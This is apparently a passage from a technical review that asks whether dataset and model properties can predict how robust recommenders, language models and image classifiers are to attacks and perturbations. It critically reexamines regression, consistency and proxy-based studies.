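This table shows how much of the variation in attack effect the six properties account for, from the lowest to the highest of the six strategies. The figures are adjusted R², which includes a small penalty for each additional property.

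| Recommender | ML-20M | Yelp | LFM-1b |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-kNN | 76–86% | 78–84% | 67% |
| Item-kNN | 82–91% | 76–82% | 66–67% |
| Matrix factorisation | 77–85% | 86–91% | 78–79% |

Attacks usually had less effect on denser datasets. The density coefficient is negative in 49 of the 54 regressions and statistically significant in 53. For the random attack on user-kNN with ML-20M, doubling the density lowers the fitted effect by about 6 points, from an average of 18. Merra suggests that more genuine ratings make the similarities between users more accurate, which reduces the influence of fake profiles.

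However, the five exceptions all concern matrix factorisation on Yelp, where the formula fits best. There, denser data made five of the six attack strategies more effective, and doubling the density added about 12 points to the effect of the random attack. A high R² therefore doesn't mean that the fitted relationship holds generally.

Attacks were also more effective when there were more users per item, perhaps because a promoted item has fewer items to outrank when the catalogue is small. The coefficient for users per item is positive in all 54 regressions and significant in 41. Rating spread is significant in only four regressions, and chance alone would produce about three. The coefficients for the Gini indices have no consistent sign. For the random attack on matrix factorisation, a rise of 0.1 in the item Gini index lowers the fitted effect by 13 points on Yelp and raises it by 14 on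 LFM-1b.

The individual coefficients are hard to interpret because the properties probably varied together. According to Merra, the sampling procedure accepted only samples with a density between 0.05% and 1%, but the listed densities go up to 8.5%. Some samples are also far smaller than 100 users by 100 items. Dropping users and items without ratings after checking the density would explain both. In a small random sample most users have no ratings, so dropping them makes the sample smaller and denser.

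The coefficients for LFM-1b show signs of this problem. For the random attack on user-kNN, the density coefficient alone implies a fall of more than 200 points between the least dense and the densest sample. An attack can't add more than 100 points, so the other coefficients have to offset it. The combined prediction may still fit well, but the separate effect of density remains uncertain.

The smallest samples also represent a real service poorly. One from LFM-1b has only 168 user-item pairs, which could be 14 users and 12 artists. A top-ten list would then contain most of the catalogue, and a single fake profile would be more than 1% of the number of users.

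### From fitting to predicting

R² measures how well a regression fits the results used to set its coefficients. Prediction means estimating results that were not used to set them. Merra explicitly draws this distinction and describes the study's aim as explanatory, not predictive. Neither the thesis nor the conference presentation by Deldjoo and colleagues includes a test on samples or datasets kept out of the regression.

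The formula would probably work almost as well on new samples drawn in the same way from the same dataset. Each regression has 600 samples and only six properties, so it can fit little noise, and the adjusted R² is at most half a point below the ordinary one. This would be interpolation, as in the random splits Dang and colleagues used for text.

The formula fitted to the samples does not extend reliably even to the full datasets. All three are less dense than any sample taken from them, and they have between about 200 and 100,000 times as many user-item pairs as the largest sample. For the random attack on user-kNN with LFM-1b, each tenfold increase in size lowers the fitted effect by 63 points. Five such increases would lower it by more than 300 points, which is impossible. A company that fitted the formula to small samples of its own data could not safely apply it to its whole service.

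Deldjoo and colleagues pooled all 1,800 samples for each recommender and strategy, and the regressions accounted for 74% to 85% of the variation. Density had a negative coefficient in all 18 regressions, so the pooled results don't show the exception for matrix factorisation on Yelp. Merra concludes that the findings apply to a broad range of domains, but the pooled analysis may not establish that they hold for new datasets.

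But the pooled regression gives each dataset its own constant, and those constants do much of the work. For the random attack on user-kNN, they are:

| Dataset | Constant in the pooled regression | Constant in the separate regression |
|---|---|---|
| ML-20M | 17.9 points | 17.9 points |
| Yelp | 60.8 points | 60.9 points |
| LFM-1b | 71.6 points | 71.7 points |

The near-perfect match implies that Deldjoo and colleagues measured each property relative to the average of its own dataset. An average sample of film ratings and an average sample of music ratings would then both score zero on every property. The six properties can explain why one Yelp sample is more vulnerable than another, but the 54-point difference between ML-20M and LFM-1b comes entirely from the constants.

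The regression would have no constant for a new dataset of book ratings. For an average sample, it would predict 18 points with the constant for films and 72 with the constant for music. The properties might supply the missing constant if the regression used their actual values, but three datasets are too few to determine the weights of six properties. Density alone would not be enough, since the samples from ML-20M and LFM-1b have similar average densities (1.9% and 1.6%) but very different vulnerability.

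One test would be to fit the formula to two of the datasets, without separate constants for each dataset, and predict the effect of the attacks on the third. The simulations needed already exist. With only three datasets, the test could show that the method fails, but a success would be weak evidence that it works in general.

### Perturbed embeddings and a defended model

Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings*, studied the same question but altered the embeddings instead of the ratings. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that a matrix factorisation model has learned for its users and items. They wanted to find out whether a small change to these numbers, such as an update after new users join, could ruin the recommendations. They don't expect an attacker to break in and edit the numbers.

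Ten samples of ML-1M, a set of a million film ratings, each excluded users and items with fewer than k ratings, for values of k between 10 and 100. Projected gradient descent (PGD) then perturbed the embeddings by repeatedly following the gradient in the most harmful direction. Ranking quality fell by 43.8% in a sample with a density of 5.1% and by 28.9% in one with a density of 13.9%.

Adversarial training almost removed this relationship. With each additional percentage point of density, fitted damage falls by 0.96 points for the ordinary model but by only 0.04 points for a model trained to withstand single-step perturbations. Between the two densities above, fitted damage therefore differs by 8.5 points for the ordinary model and 0.3 for the defended one.

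PGD still halved the defended model's ranking quality on the full ML-1M dataset, averaged over different numbers of steps, so there was still damage to predict. A formula fitted to ordinary models would wrongly predict that density protects the defended model about as much as it protects ordinary ones. Dang's predictions for adversarially trained text classifiers could be wrong in the same way.

The ten samples can't show which property protects the ordinary model, because raising k makes the data denser and smaller and also changes the ratio of users to items. Anelli and colleagues report that damage grew with size and with the number of users per item, but both patterns could be due to density. The fitted line is also only a rough summary. Its slope is 0.96 points per percentage point of density, while the two measured falls in ranking quality imply a slope of 1.7.

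### Graph-based and newer recommenders

Many recent recommenders treat the ratings table as a graph that links each user to the items they have rated, and use a neural network to pass information along the links. No published study appears to have used dataset properties to predict how well attacks on these systems work. *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (2018), which tested an earlier kind of graph-based system, found that every attack worked better on a dataset of videos than on one of films. The data evidently mattered, but two datasets are too few to tell which property was responsible.

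Attacks have also moved from hand-made profiles, like the six strategies above, to designs that target the weaknesses of a particular architecture, according to the survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (2024). In the 2018 experiments, an attack designed for graph-based systems was already much more effective than the random, average and bandwagon attacks.

Malitesta, Mancino and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Graph Neural Networks in Recommender Systems*, use the same regression method to explain how accurate graph neural networks are when they are not under attack. They add graph properties, such as the average number of links per user and how much the neighbourhoods of similar users overlap. In the case study they describe, three networks were generally more accurate when users and items had more links, while the effect of overlap depended on the network.

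Their sampling method, which removes between 70% and 90% of either the users and items or the links, would suit a study of attacks better than Deldjoo's. Removing links deletes ratings but leaves most users and items in place, so density can vary with less change in size. The samples' densities also range above and below that of each full dataset. Using the method to study robustness would require adding fake users to each of the 1,800 samples, retraining the networks and keeping whole datasets out of the regression for testing.

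## Can accuracy on a task stand in for robustness tests of language models?

Accuracy predicts fairly well which tasks a language model will answer consistently, but not which of two similar models will be more consistent on the same task. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argued in February 2026 that consistency comes with mastery of a task, and concluded that researchers could perhaps spend less effort measuring robustness separately. If so, predicting robustness would take very little extra work, because developers already measure accuracy on most of the tasks they care about.

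### Nine models, 24 versions of every question

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested nine open-weight models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. Each model answered every question in 24 versions, which combined two phrasings of the prompt, two or four worked examples, two temperatures and three noise settings (no noise, a tab or other character in place of each space, or a random string at the beginning and end). This produced 129,600 answers.

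| Dataset | Task | Average performance | Range across the nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Decide whether a film review is positive | 97% | 95–97% |
| BoolQ | Answer yes or no about a passage | 92% | 88–94% |
| MMLU | Answer exam questions in many subjects | 76% | 70–84% |
| RewardBench | Pick the better of two responses | 73% | 67–78% |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer harder exam questions | 61% | 50–80% |
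| GPQA | Answer graduate-level science questions | 45% | 34–68% |

The fitted line described earlier is based on 54 pairs of model and dataset and has an R² of 0.924 and a slope of 1.05. On IMDB, the easiest dataset, the models gave the same answer to all 24 versions of a review for between 81% and 94% of the reviews. The six datasets rank in the same order when the average relative drop in performance is used instead.

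### What chance would produce

A model that is nearly always right will sometimes be consistent by chance. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues therefore compare each model with a random baseline that has the same probability p of answering each version of each question correctly, where p is the model's performance. The baseline's chance of 24 right answers in a row is then p²⁴.

| Performance | 24 independent answers all right | Lowest possible consistency |
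|---|---|---|
| 99% | 79% | 76% |
| 97% | 48% | 28% |
| 95% | 29% | 0% |
| 92% | 14% | 0% |
| 80% | 0.5% | 0% |

The measured consistency was far above this baseline, by an average of 43 points on IMDB and 63 points on BoolQ.

The last column of the table shows how much performance and consistency depend on each other simply because they are calculated from the same answers. A model with 97% performance gives 72 wrong answers out of 2,400. If each falls on a different question, 72 questions have inconsistent answers and 28 have consistent ones. Below about 96% performance, there are enough wrong answers to affect every question, so consistency could be zero. Consistency could also be 100% at any level of performance, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. The correlation therefore doesn't follow from the definitions alone.

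But beating the baseline is easy, because the baseline treats all questions as equally hard. Suppose a model knows the answers to 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions and guesses on the other ten. Its performance is about 95% and its consistency about 90%, roughly 60 points above the baseline. The gap is useful evidence that the model's errors cluster on certain questions, so perturbations disturb far fewer questions than independent errors would. It doesn't show that mastering a task makes a model robust in any other way.

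The same example also explains the slope. Each further question the model learns adds one point to consistency and half a point to performance, for a slope of 2. With four answer options, a guess is right a quarter of the time and the slope is 1.33. If guesses were never right, the slope would be 1. So a slope slightly above 1 is roughly what to expect from any model that is confident in some answers and not in others.

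Some of the inconsistency may not come from the changes to the prompt. All runs used a temperature of 0.2 or 0.6, so a model could have given different answers to an identical prompt. Running one unchanged prompt 24 times would show how often this happens, but Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report no such control.

### Equal accuracy, unequal consistency

On BoolQ, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b both score about 94%, so each gave about 144 wrong answers out of 2,400. But the larger model's answers varied on 22 of the 100 questions (78% consistency) and the smaller model's on 44 (56% consistency). Accuracy doesn't measure how many questions the errors are spread over. With 100 questions, the sampling error on this 22-point gap is about 6 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. On MMLU, where the two models' performance differs by six points, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report a 40%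 difference in consistency.

The more accurate model can even be the less consistent one. Llama 4 Scout scored 88% on BoolQ, six points below gpt-oss-20b, but it exceeded its random baseline by 70.4 points, which puts its consistency at about 75%. gpt-oss-20b's answers depend on the version of the question in 44% of cases, compared with about 25% for Scout.

R² is high despite these cases because it mostly reflects differences between datasets. Going by the published scores, about 87% of the variation in performance is between datasets, and 13% is between models on the same dataset. Someone choosing a model for one task needs the line to explain the variation between models.

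The published figures also imply that the line predicts consistency with a root-mean-square error of about 6 points. If the errors for two models are independent, the predicted difference between them is typically off by about 8 points. On IMDB, the nine models are within two points of one another in performance, so the line predicts a spread of about two points in consistency, but the actual spread was 13 points.

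A natural alternative to the line would be a lookup table of each dataset's average consistency, which would not require the model's accuracy score. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues do not report this comparison, so it is unclear how much a model's own accuracy improves the prediction once the task is known.

Task accuracy is more useful for predicting average accuracy under these light perturbations. Averaged over the nine models, changing a single factor, such as noise or temperature, typically moved performance by no more than about three points on any dataset. A tester who cares only about the average score could probably skip most of these tests, but the average can stay stable even when many individual answers change, because the changes can cancel out.

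### Questions about tables

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also looked at existing results from ToRR, a benchmark with ten datasets of questions about tables. Most of its tasks require the model to write an answer instead of choosing one. Across datasets, the correlation between performance and robustness was 0.91, so performance accounts for 83% of the variation in robustness.

ToRR defines robustness differently, as 1 minus the average difference between a model's best and worst scores across the versions of each question. A model that fails every version of a question has a difference of zero, so it counts as perfectly robust on that question. The table shows five of the 14 models on two of the datasets, WikiTableQuestions (questions about Wikipedia tables) and FinQA (questions about financial reports).

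| Model | WikiTableQuestions: performance | Robustness | FinQA: performance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.51 |

On WikiTableQuestions, the correlation between accuracy and robustness across all 14 models is 0.98, so accuracy can rank models by robustness well when they differ widely in ability. Three weak models account for much of this correlation. Among the eleven models that score at least 0.80, it is 0.73, and Qwen2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku are one point apart in accuracy but 14 points apart in robustness.

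On FinQA, the correlation between accuracy and robustness is −0.11. Llama 3.1 8B answers almost nothing correctly but has the highest robustness of all 14 models, because it fails nearly every version of most questions. Without it, the correlation is 0.61. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues support their view with pairs such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which both score 0.43 and have robustness of 0.56 and 0.57. For a model with very low accuracy, though, the relationship depends on whether the measure counts consistent failure as robustness.

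Ashury-Tahan and colleagues limit their conclusions to light changes that preserve meaning, and they caution that the results may not extend to strong adversarial attacks or models that use tools. Because of cost, they tested no closed models in their own experiments. They nevertheless suggest that very high performance could indicate that a model is ready for reliable use, including in fields such as health care. But even on IMDB, for 6% to 19% of the reviews, at least one of the 24 versions changed the answer. That much inconsistency may be unacceptable for sorting patients, even if it is acceptable for sorting film reviews.

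### Predicting which questions and wordings are sensitive

A developer also can't tell from a single accuracy score which questions a model will answer differently after a rewording, or which wording of a question will give the worst result.

In *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025) built PromptSET, a dataset for predicting from the prompt alone whether a model will answer correctly. They took 11,469 questions from two question-answering collections, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and had language models write nine rewordings of each. They ran all the versions on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo and recorded which answers were correct.

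None of the tested methods was good at predicting whether a model would answer a prompt correctly. On TriviaQA, the best was a fine-tuned BERT classifier, with an accuracy of about 66%. The published precision and recall imply that the models answered a little under half of these prompts correctly, so always predicting failure would have been right 52–55% of the time. On HotpotQA, the models answered only about 11% of prompts correctly, so always predicting failure would have been right about 89% of the time. The most accurate method there reached 71%. Asking a model to predict its own success was no better, since Llama predicted success on about 97% of the TriviaQA prompts.

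These scores don't directly measure how well a method predicts sensitivity to wording. A method could do well by recognising hard questions and giving the same prediction for all ten versions of each, and the user would learn nothing about the effect of wording. Some of the rewordings may also be faulty. In one example from Razavi and colleagues, the original question asks in which city the Blue and White Niles meet, and the rewording asks for the "geographical location". The model gave a confluence in Sudan instead of Khartoum, and the answer counted as an error.

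The results support a link between accuracy and consistency for individual questions. A model that answered the original question correctly tended to answer many of the rewordings correctly too, but if it got the original wrong, it most often answered only one of the ten versions correctly.

The effect of wording itself is much harder to predict. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) took varied user requests, wrote ten paraphrases of each, and checked the paraphrases by hand for meaning and fluency. They tested seven models from 2023 and 2024 and scored each response by its estimated chance of beating one from GPT-4 Turbo. Llama 2 70B scored 29% on average, 55% with the best wording of each request, and 9% with the worst.

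Different models had different worst wordings. Only 2% of requests had the same worst wording for all three Llama 2 models, and almost none had the same one for all seven. Cao and colleagues also compared the full rankings of the wordings using Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that is 1 when all the rankings are identical. Random rankings by m models give an average W of 1/m, so the value for a small group looks high even without any real agreement. Subtracting this effect gives the average correlation between two models' rankings:

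average rank correlation = (m × W − 1) / (m − 1)

| Models | Kendall's W | W from random rankings | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Gemma models | 0.548 | 0.500 | 0.10 |
| Three Llama 2 models | 0.443 | 0.333 | 0.16 |
| All seven models | 0.238 | 0.143 | 0.11 |

The agreement within each family is barely above chance, though Cao and colleagues describe it as moderate. A predictor that uses only the text of the prompt must give every model the same ranking, so it could not be accurate for most of them.

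Access to the model did not help much in predicting which wording of a request would work better. Cao and colleagues tried perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. Lower perplexity went with better responses on about as many requests as it went with worse ones. They also trained a small network to pick the better of two wordings from the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. The network's accuracy was close to 50%. When they prompted the models to choose between the best and worst wordings of a request, the most accurate, Llama 2 70B, chose correctly 59% of the time.

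Hidden states are more informative about differences between questions. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes, which are simple formulas applied to hidden states, on trivia questions. Using hidden states from after the model had seen the question but before it began to answer, the probes predicted whether the answer would be right, including on other knowledge datasets. The two results are compatible, because a model's hidden states may reflect whether it knows a fact without reflecting which of two equivalent wordings will produce a better response.

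Chance may also make the worst wording hard to predict. With eleven versions of each request, the best and worst scores will be far apart even if the differences are random. The average gap for Llama 2 70B grows from 16 points with two versions to 45 with eleven. If part of the gap comes from randomness in the response or the judge's verdict, that part is unpredictable. Scoring repeated responses to an unchanged prompt would show how large it is.

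Other researchers have tried to measure or explain sensitivity. *POSIX* (2024) proposes an index that accounts for how likely the model is to give each response, since these probabilities can change even when the answer does not. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) treats the model as a mathematical function and uses a Taylor expansion to approximate how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. Both approaches require the model itself, so neither could use a property of the data alone in place of testing.

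### Accuracy on the line

Research on image classifiers provides much broader evidence that clean accuracy can predict accuracy on changed data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared over 3,000 trained models on ordinary test images and on images from other sources or with artificial changes. For many kinds of change, the models fell close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on changed data) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(clean accuracy) + b

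Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal-curve function used earlier for the limit from concentration. If a is 0.7 and b is 0, a model with 95% clean accuracy would have about 87% accuracy on the changed data, and a model with 80% would have about 72%.

| Change to the CIFAR-10 test images | R² of the line |
|---|---|
| New photographs collected in a similar way | 0.997 |
| Fog | 0.990 |
| Brightness | 0.940 |
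| Random noise, independent at each pixel | 0.44 |
| Random noise with the same pixel correlations as the images | 0.93 |

Each of these lines compares models on one pair of test sets, so differences between tasks can't inflate R² as they can in Ashury-Tahan's results. But the models range from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks, which makes a high R² easier to reach than with a few similar networks.

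The low value for independent noise shows that the linear relationship can fail for an ordinary corruption. It also failed for tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data, where models with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Miller and colleagues also show in a mathematical model that the relationship can break down when an adversary who knows the models chooses the change. This fits the attack results for image classifiers, where training methods with similar clean accuracy can give very different accuracy under attack.

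*Data Curation Matters* (2025) explains that a developer who knows the slope and intercept of the line can predict a new model's accuracy on changed data from its accuracy on the original data. But fitting the line requires running the changed test on many models, and each kind of change needs its own line. The method saves tests on later models if they follow the same line. Miller and colleagues found that models trained on other data sometimes did not. For example, ImageNet classifiers applied to CIFAR-10 without further training formed a separate line. This is a concern for language models because their training data differ and are often undisclosed.

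More recent work has found further exceptions. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) used digits whose colour was a misleading clue to the label. The usual trend broke down when models completely fitted mislabelled training examples, but held when training stopped early. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue that many benchmarks show the trend because they leave out the changes that would make such clues harmful.

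In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the linear relationship between accuracy on clean data and accuracy on changed data can also result from pooling different kinds of examples. They searched for groups of related images on which models with higher clean accuracy were not more accurate on the changed data, and found such groups across widely used benchmarks. A developer who relied on the overall relationship could correctly predict a model's average accuracy and still choose the worse model for one of these groups.

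## Does a prediction carry over to another model or another perturbation?

A predictor that uses only dataset properties predicts the same robustness for every model trained on a dataset, although those models can differ widely. Predictions carry over best between models with similar designs and training. They carry over less well between perturbations. A network that does well against a weak attack can do badly against a strong one, and a change in training can make a network more robust to corruption but less so to attack.

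### The same data, different models

Suppose a tester measures attack success rates for two models on two datasets.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Best single prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Dataset B | 60% | 80% | 70% |

A predictor that uses only dataset properties is off by 10 points on every rate, and its R² is 0.69. Adding more properties can't improve this, because the R² of such a predictor can't exceed the share of the variation that is between datasets.

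Here a fixed correction for each model would repair the predictions, because model 2's rate is always 20 points higher. But if the rates on dataset B were swapped, to 80% for model 1 and 60% for model 2, the R² would still be 0.69 and no fixed correction for each model would help.

*Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, 2023) tested 6,466 small image classifiers from NAS-Bench-201 to find out how much architecture alone can affect robustness. The networks share a training procedure, training images and an overall layout, and differ only in a repeated block with six connections. Each connection is one of five operations: a small convolution, a larger convolution, average pooling, a direct copy, or nothing.

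Among 408 networks with the same number of parameters, accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over four attacks, ranged from about 20% to 41%. Any single prediction for all 408 would be more than 10 points off for either the most or the least robust network. The most robust networks tended to apply their convolutions one after another, which suggests that the arrangement of the operations matters as well as their number.

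These differences are larger than the errors of 4.5 to 7.5 points in Dang's test on new but closely related types of model. However, NAS-Bench-201 includes some very poor designs that nobody would use. Models that people do use can also differ widely. For example, the two gpt-oss models differ by 22 points in consistency.

### Fine-tuning chains

Developers often take a classifier that someone else trained and fine-tune it for their own task. Qin, Li and colleagues studied this practice on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, in *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024). They attacked 20 classifiers with six methods, using 100 texts from each of four sets of English reviews. The attacks' average success rate ranged from 30% to 78% across models, with an overall mean of 52.7%.

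Every model was attacked with texts from the same sources, but the models were not all trained on the same data, so this range doesn't show how much models with the same training data differ. Some of the models also do quite different tasks, such as detecting hate speech or analysing Japanese text. It is unclear what counts as a wrong answer when a model that sorts company reports by topic receives a film review.

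Qin and colleagues found that the choice of review dataset had little effect on attack success. This doesn't contradict Dang's results, because Dang's features describe a model's training data, and because Qin's four sets of English reviews are fairly similar.

Qin and colleagues studied ten "fine-tuning chains", pairs of models in which one is a fine-tuned version of the other. After fine-tuning, attacks succeeded more often in all eight chains based on the BERT architecture, by an average of 16.84 percentage points, but less often in both chains based on ELECTRA. The paper's abstract gives an average rise of 12.60% for fine-tuning in general, while its introduction gives the same figure for BERT. The figure is probably the average over all ten chains, in which case the success rate for the ELECTRA chains fell by an average of about 4 points.

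Two chains account for much of the rise in the BERT group. One rose by more than 30 points and the other by more than 35, so the remaining six rose by less than 12 on average. The first starts with a model that detects hate speech in tweets and ends with one that, judging by its name, detects harassment in Spanish tweets. Attacking the Spanish model with English reviews may be a poor test of its robustness in normal use. The second starts with FinBERT, which classifies the sentiment of financial text, and ends with a model for environmental and social topics. Two other chains start with FinBERT, so the eight results are not fully independent.

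Qin and colleagues suggest that ELECTRA benefits from its original training on detecting replaced words. That is plausible, since many text attacks replace words, but two chains are too few to establish it. One concerns signs of suicidal thoughts and the other concerns Malay and English text, so the task or the data could also be responsible.

Fine-tuning left some weaknesses in place. Attacks on a fine-tuned model succeeded on 78.57% of the texts where they had succeeded against the original model, compared with 58.24% of texts overall. Results for the original model can therefore help predict which texts will be vulnerable after fine-tuning, even when the overall success rate has changed.

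### Measuring the architecture

Researchers can distinguish models without attacking them by measuring the architecture as well as the data. Those who search for good network designs use zero-cost proxies, which are numbers they can compute from an untrained network, often with a single forward and backward pass on a small batch of images. Simple proxies are counts of parameters or arithmetic operations. Others measure how differently the network responds to different images, or how much removing some connections would change the loss.

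Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper (2023), in *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies*, computed 15 proxies for each of the 6,466 networks. They fitted a random forest to 80% of the networks and tested it on the rest. The attacks were FGSM; PGD with 40 steps; APGD, a version of PGD that takes 100 steps and adjusts the step size; and Square, a black-box attack that searches at random. Each attack could change each pixel by at most 1/255. The table gives R² on CIFAR-10.

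| Predicted accuracy | All 15 proxies | Most important proxy alone |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Under FGSM | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| Under PGD | 0.65 | −0.31 |
| Under APGD | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| Under Square | 0.75 | 0.16 |

A single proxy predicts clean accuracy well but barely predicts accuracy under PGD or APGD. A forest that combines the proxies predicts accuracy under attack much better, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.88 across CIFAR-10 and two other image datasets. No single proxy is essential, because the forest predicted almost as well without the most important one.

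Lukasik and colleagues also report scores for predicting clean accuracy and accuracy under attack together. For PGD on CIFAR-10, the joint R² is 0.81, the average of 0.97 for clean accuracy and 0.65 for accuracy under PGD. The joint score therefore makes robustness look more predictable than it is.

All these results test the forest on networks similar to those it was trained on. A network in this collection has up to 24 neighbours that differ from it in only one operation, and about four in five of them would be in the training data. The forest could score well by matching a network to similar designs, so the scores are weak evidence of how well it would predict the robustness of a vision transformer or any other network outside the collection. Fitting the forest also required attack results for more than 5,000 trained networks.

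Proxies computed before training have the same values whether the network then receives ordinary or adversarial training. A formula fitted to ordinarily trained networks could therefore fail for adversarially trained ones, as with the recommenders.

Measuring the trained network avoids this problem. Jung and colleagues tested two such measures, which they also computed on untrained networks: the size of the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which describes how sharply the loss curves around an input. Both measures ranked the networks fairly well by robustness to FGSM and to small perturbations from other attacks, but not to larger perturbations, especially those from APGD.

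The Jacobian fails for large perturbations because it describes only how the output responds to very small changes in the input. Suppose that changing an input by t changes the output of one model by t + 5t² and the output of another by 2t. At t = 0 the slopes are 1 and 2, so the first model looks more stable. It is more stable for a change of 0.1, which moves its output by 0.15 and the second model's by 0.20. But it is less stable for a change of 1, which moves its output by 6 and the second model's by 2.

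Some defences can also distort measures of this kind by making the gradient uninformative, which is called gradient masking. An attack that follows the gradient then gets stuck, but the inputs that fool the model still exist. The model looks robust to a gradient-based attack that takes little compute, and it may also look robust on a measure based on the Jacobian, although an attack that searches in another way would succeed. A predictor fitted to such results would overestimate robustness. A small test with an attack that doesn't use gradients can help detect the problem.

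### From one attack to another

Predicting results under APGD from results under FGSM would save a lot of computation, because FGSM takes much less to run. Jung's data show that such predictions can be badly wrong. Jung and colleagues ran several automatic searches for the best network in the collection, guided by either clean accuracy or accuracy under FGSM. The table shows the average result of one method, local search, on CIFAR-10, again with changes of at most 1/255.

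| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | APGD | Square | Average over corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen for clean accuracy | 94.7% | 64.0% | 41.2% | 18.7% | 69.6% | 56.9% |
| Chosen for accuracy under FGSM | 93.9% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 23.2% | 69.5% | 56.6% |
| Best possible in each column | 94.7% | 69.2% | 58.9% | 54.0% | 73.6% | 58.6% |

The search guided by FGSM found networks that were almost as good as possible against FGSM. Against APGD, however, they reached only 23.2%, while another network in the collection reached 54.0%. Choosing by FGSM was still better than choosing by clean accuracy, but only by 4.5 points. The values in the last row can come from different networks, so closing the 31-point gap against APGD may mean accepting much lower clean accuracy.

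The rankings of the networks agreed more closely between two strengths of the same attack than between different attacks, so results for one attack were a better guide to that attack at another strength than to a different attack.

Results for corruptions were similar. Jung and colleagues ranked all the networks by accuracy under each of 15 corruptions and found that the rankings were mostly uncorrelated. This seems to conflict with the R² of 0.99 that Miller and colleagues found between clean accuracy and accuracy in fog. The difference is probably due partly to the measures, because a rank correlation, unlike R², gives equal weight to every pair of networks, including the many pairs that are almost equally good. The rank correlation is therefore more relevant to someone choosing between two good networks.

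### When corruption and attack pull in opposite directions

Robustness to corruption and robustness to attack can even move in opposite directions. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, showed this by changing one property of image classifiers, class selectivity, while keeping the data and architecture the same. Class selectivity measures how strongly a unit in the network prefers one class of images:

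selectivity = (average activity for the preferred class − average activity for the others) / (sum of the two averages)

A unit with an average activity of 0.9 for dogs and 0.1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8, while a unit that responds equally to every class has a selectivity of 0. Leavitt and Morcos adjusted selectivity directly by adding a term to the training loss that rewarded or penalised it.

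Lowering selectivity in a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 13.5% to 17% and helped against all 15 corruptions. It helped against 14 of 15 corruptions on a larger network, and against 14 of 19 on a smaller one trained on CIFAR-10. Under FGSM and PGD attacks, however, networks with lower selectivity were less accurate once the perturbations were large enough. Leavitt and Morcos concluded that gradient masking could not fully explain the advantage of high selectivity under attack.

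The relationship also held in the other direction. Training with AugMix, a method that mixes altered copies of images, lowered selectivity, while adversarial training with PGD raised it.

Networks with low selectivity had larger Jacobians, so their outputs were more sensitive to small changes in the input, yet they did better on corrupted images. A predictor that treats a small Jacobian as a sign of robustness would therefore rank these networks correctly for strong attacks but incorrectly for corruption.

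The two kinds of robustness don't always conflict, since adversarial training improved both in Mouton and colleagues' study of medical images. Whether one predicts the other therefore depends on why the models differ. The two may rise together if only some of the models have had adversarial training, but one rises as the other falls if the models differ mainly in selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos tested only convolutional image classifiers and caution that other models and tasks may behave differently.

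### A recent benchmark

The most recent evidence comes from models that take an instruction with some text or an image and return a choice, a yes-or-no judgement or a score instead of a written answer. Developers use them, for example, to route customer requests or to select a button on a screen. *DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 of these models on text and 17 on images.

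They tested five of the image models on both common and optimised changes. The common changes were noise, blur, altered brightness, JPEG compression and lower resolution, each at five severities. The optimised changes came from an attack that could alter each pixel by at most 8/255. In the table, the checked rates count a failure only if other language models could still find the correct answer in the altered image.

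| Model | Helped to make the optimised images | Common changes: success rate | Checked | Optimised changes: success rate | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imajev-4B | Yes | 47.2% | 26.4% | 77.7% | 62.8% |
| Visual-Jev-4B | Yes | 50.9% | 30.6% | 82.8% | 64.5% |
| Jev-Omni | Yes | 51.1% | 33.2% | 72.3% | 56.3% |
| OneJev-4B | No | 49.8% | 25.4% | 39.8% | 32.4% |
| StandardOne-8B | No | 70.4% | 47.0% | 7.0% | 6.2% |

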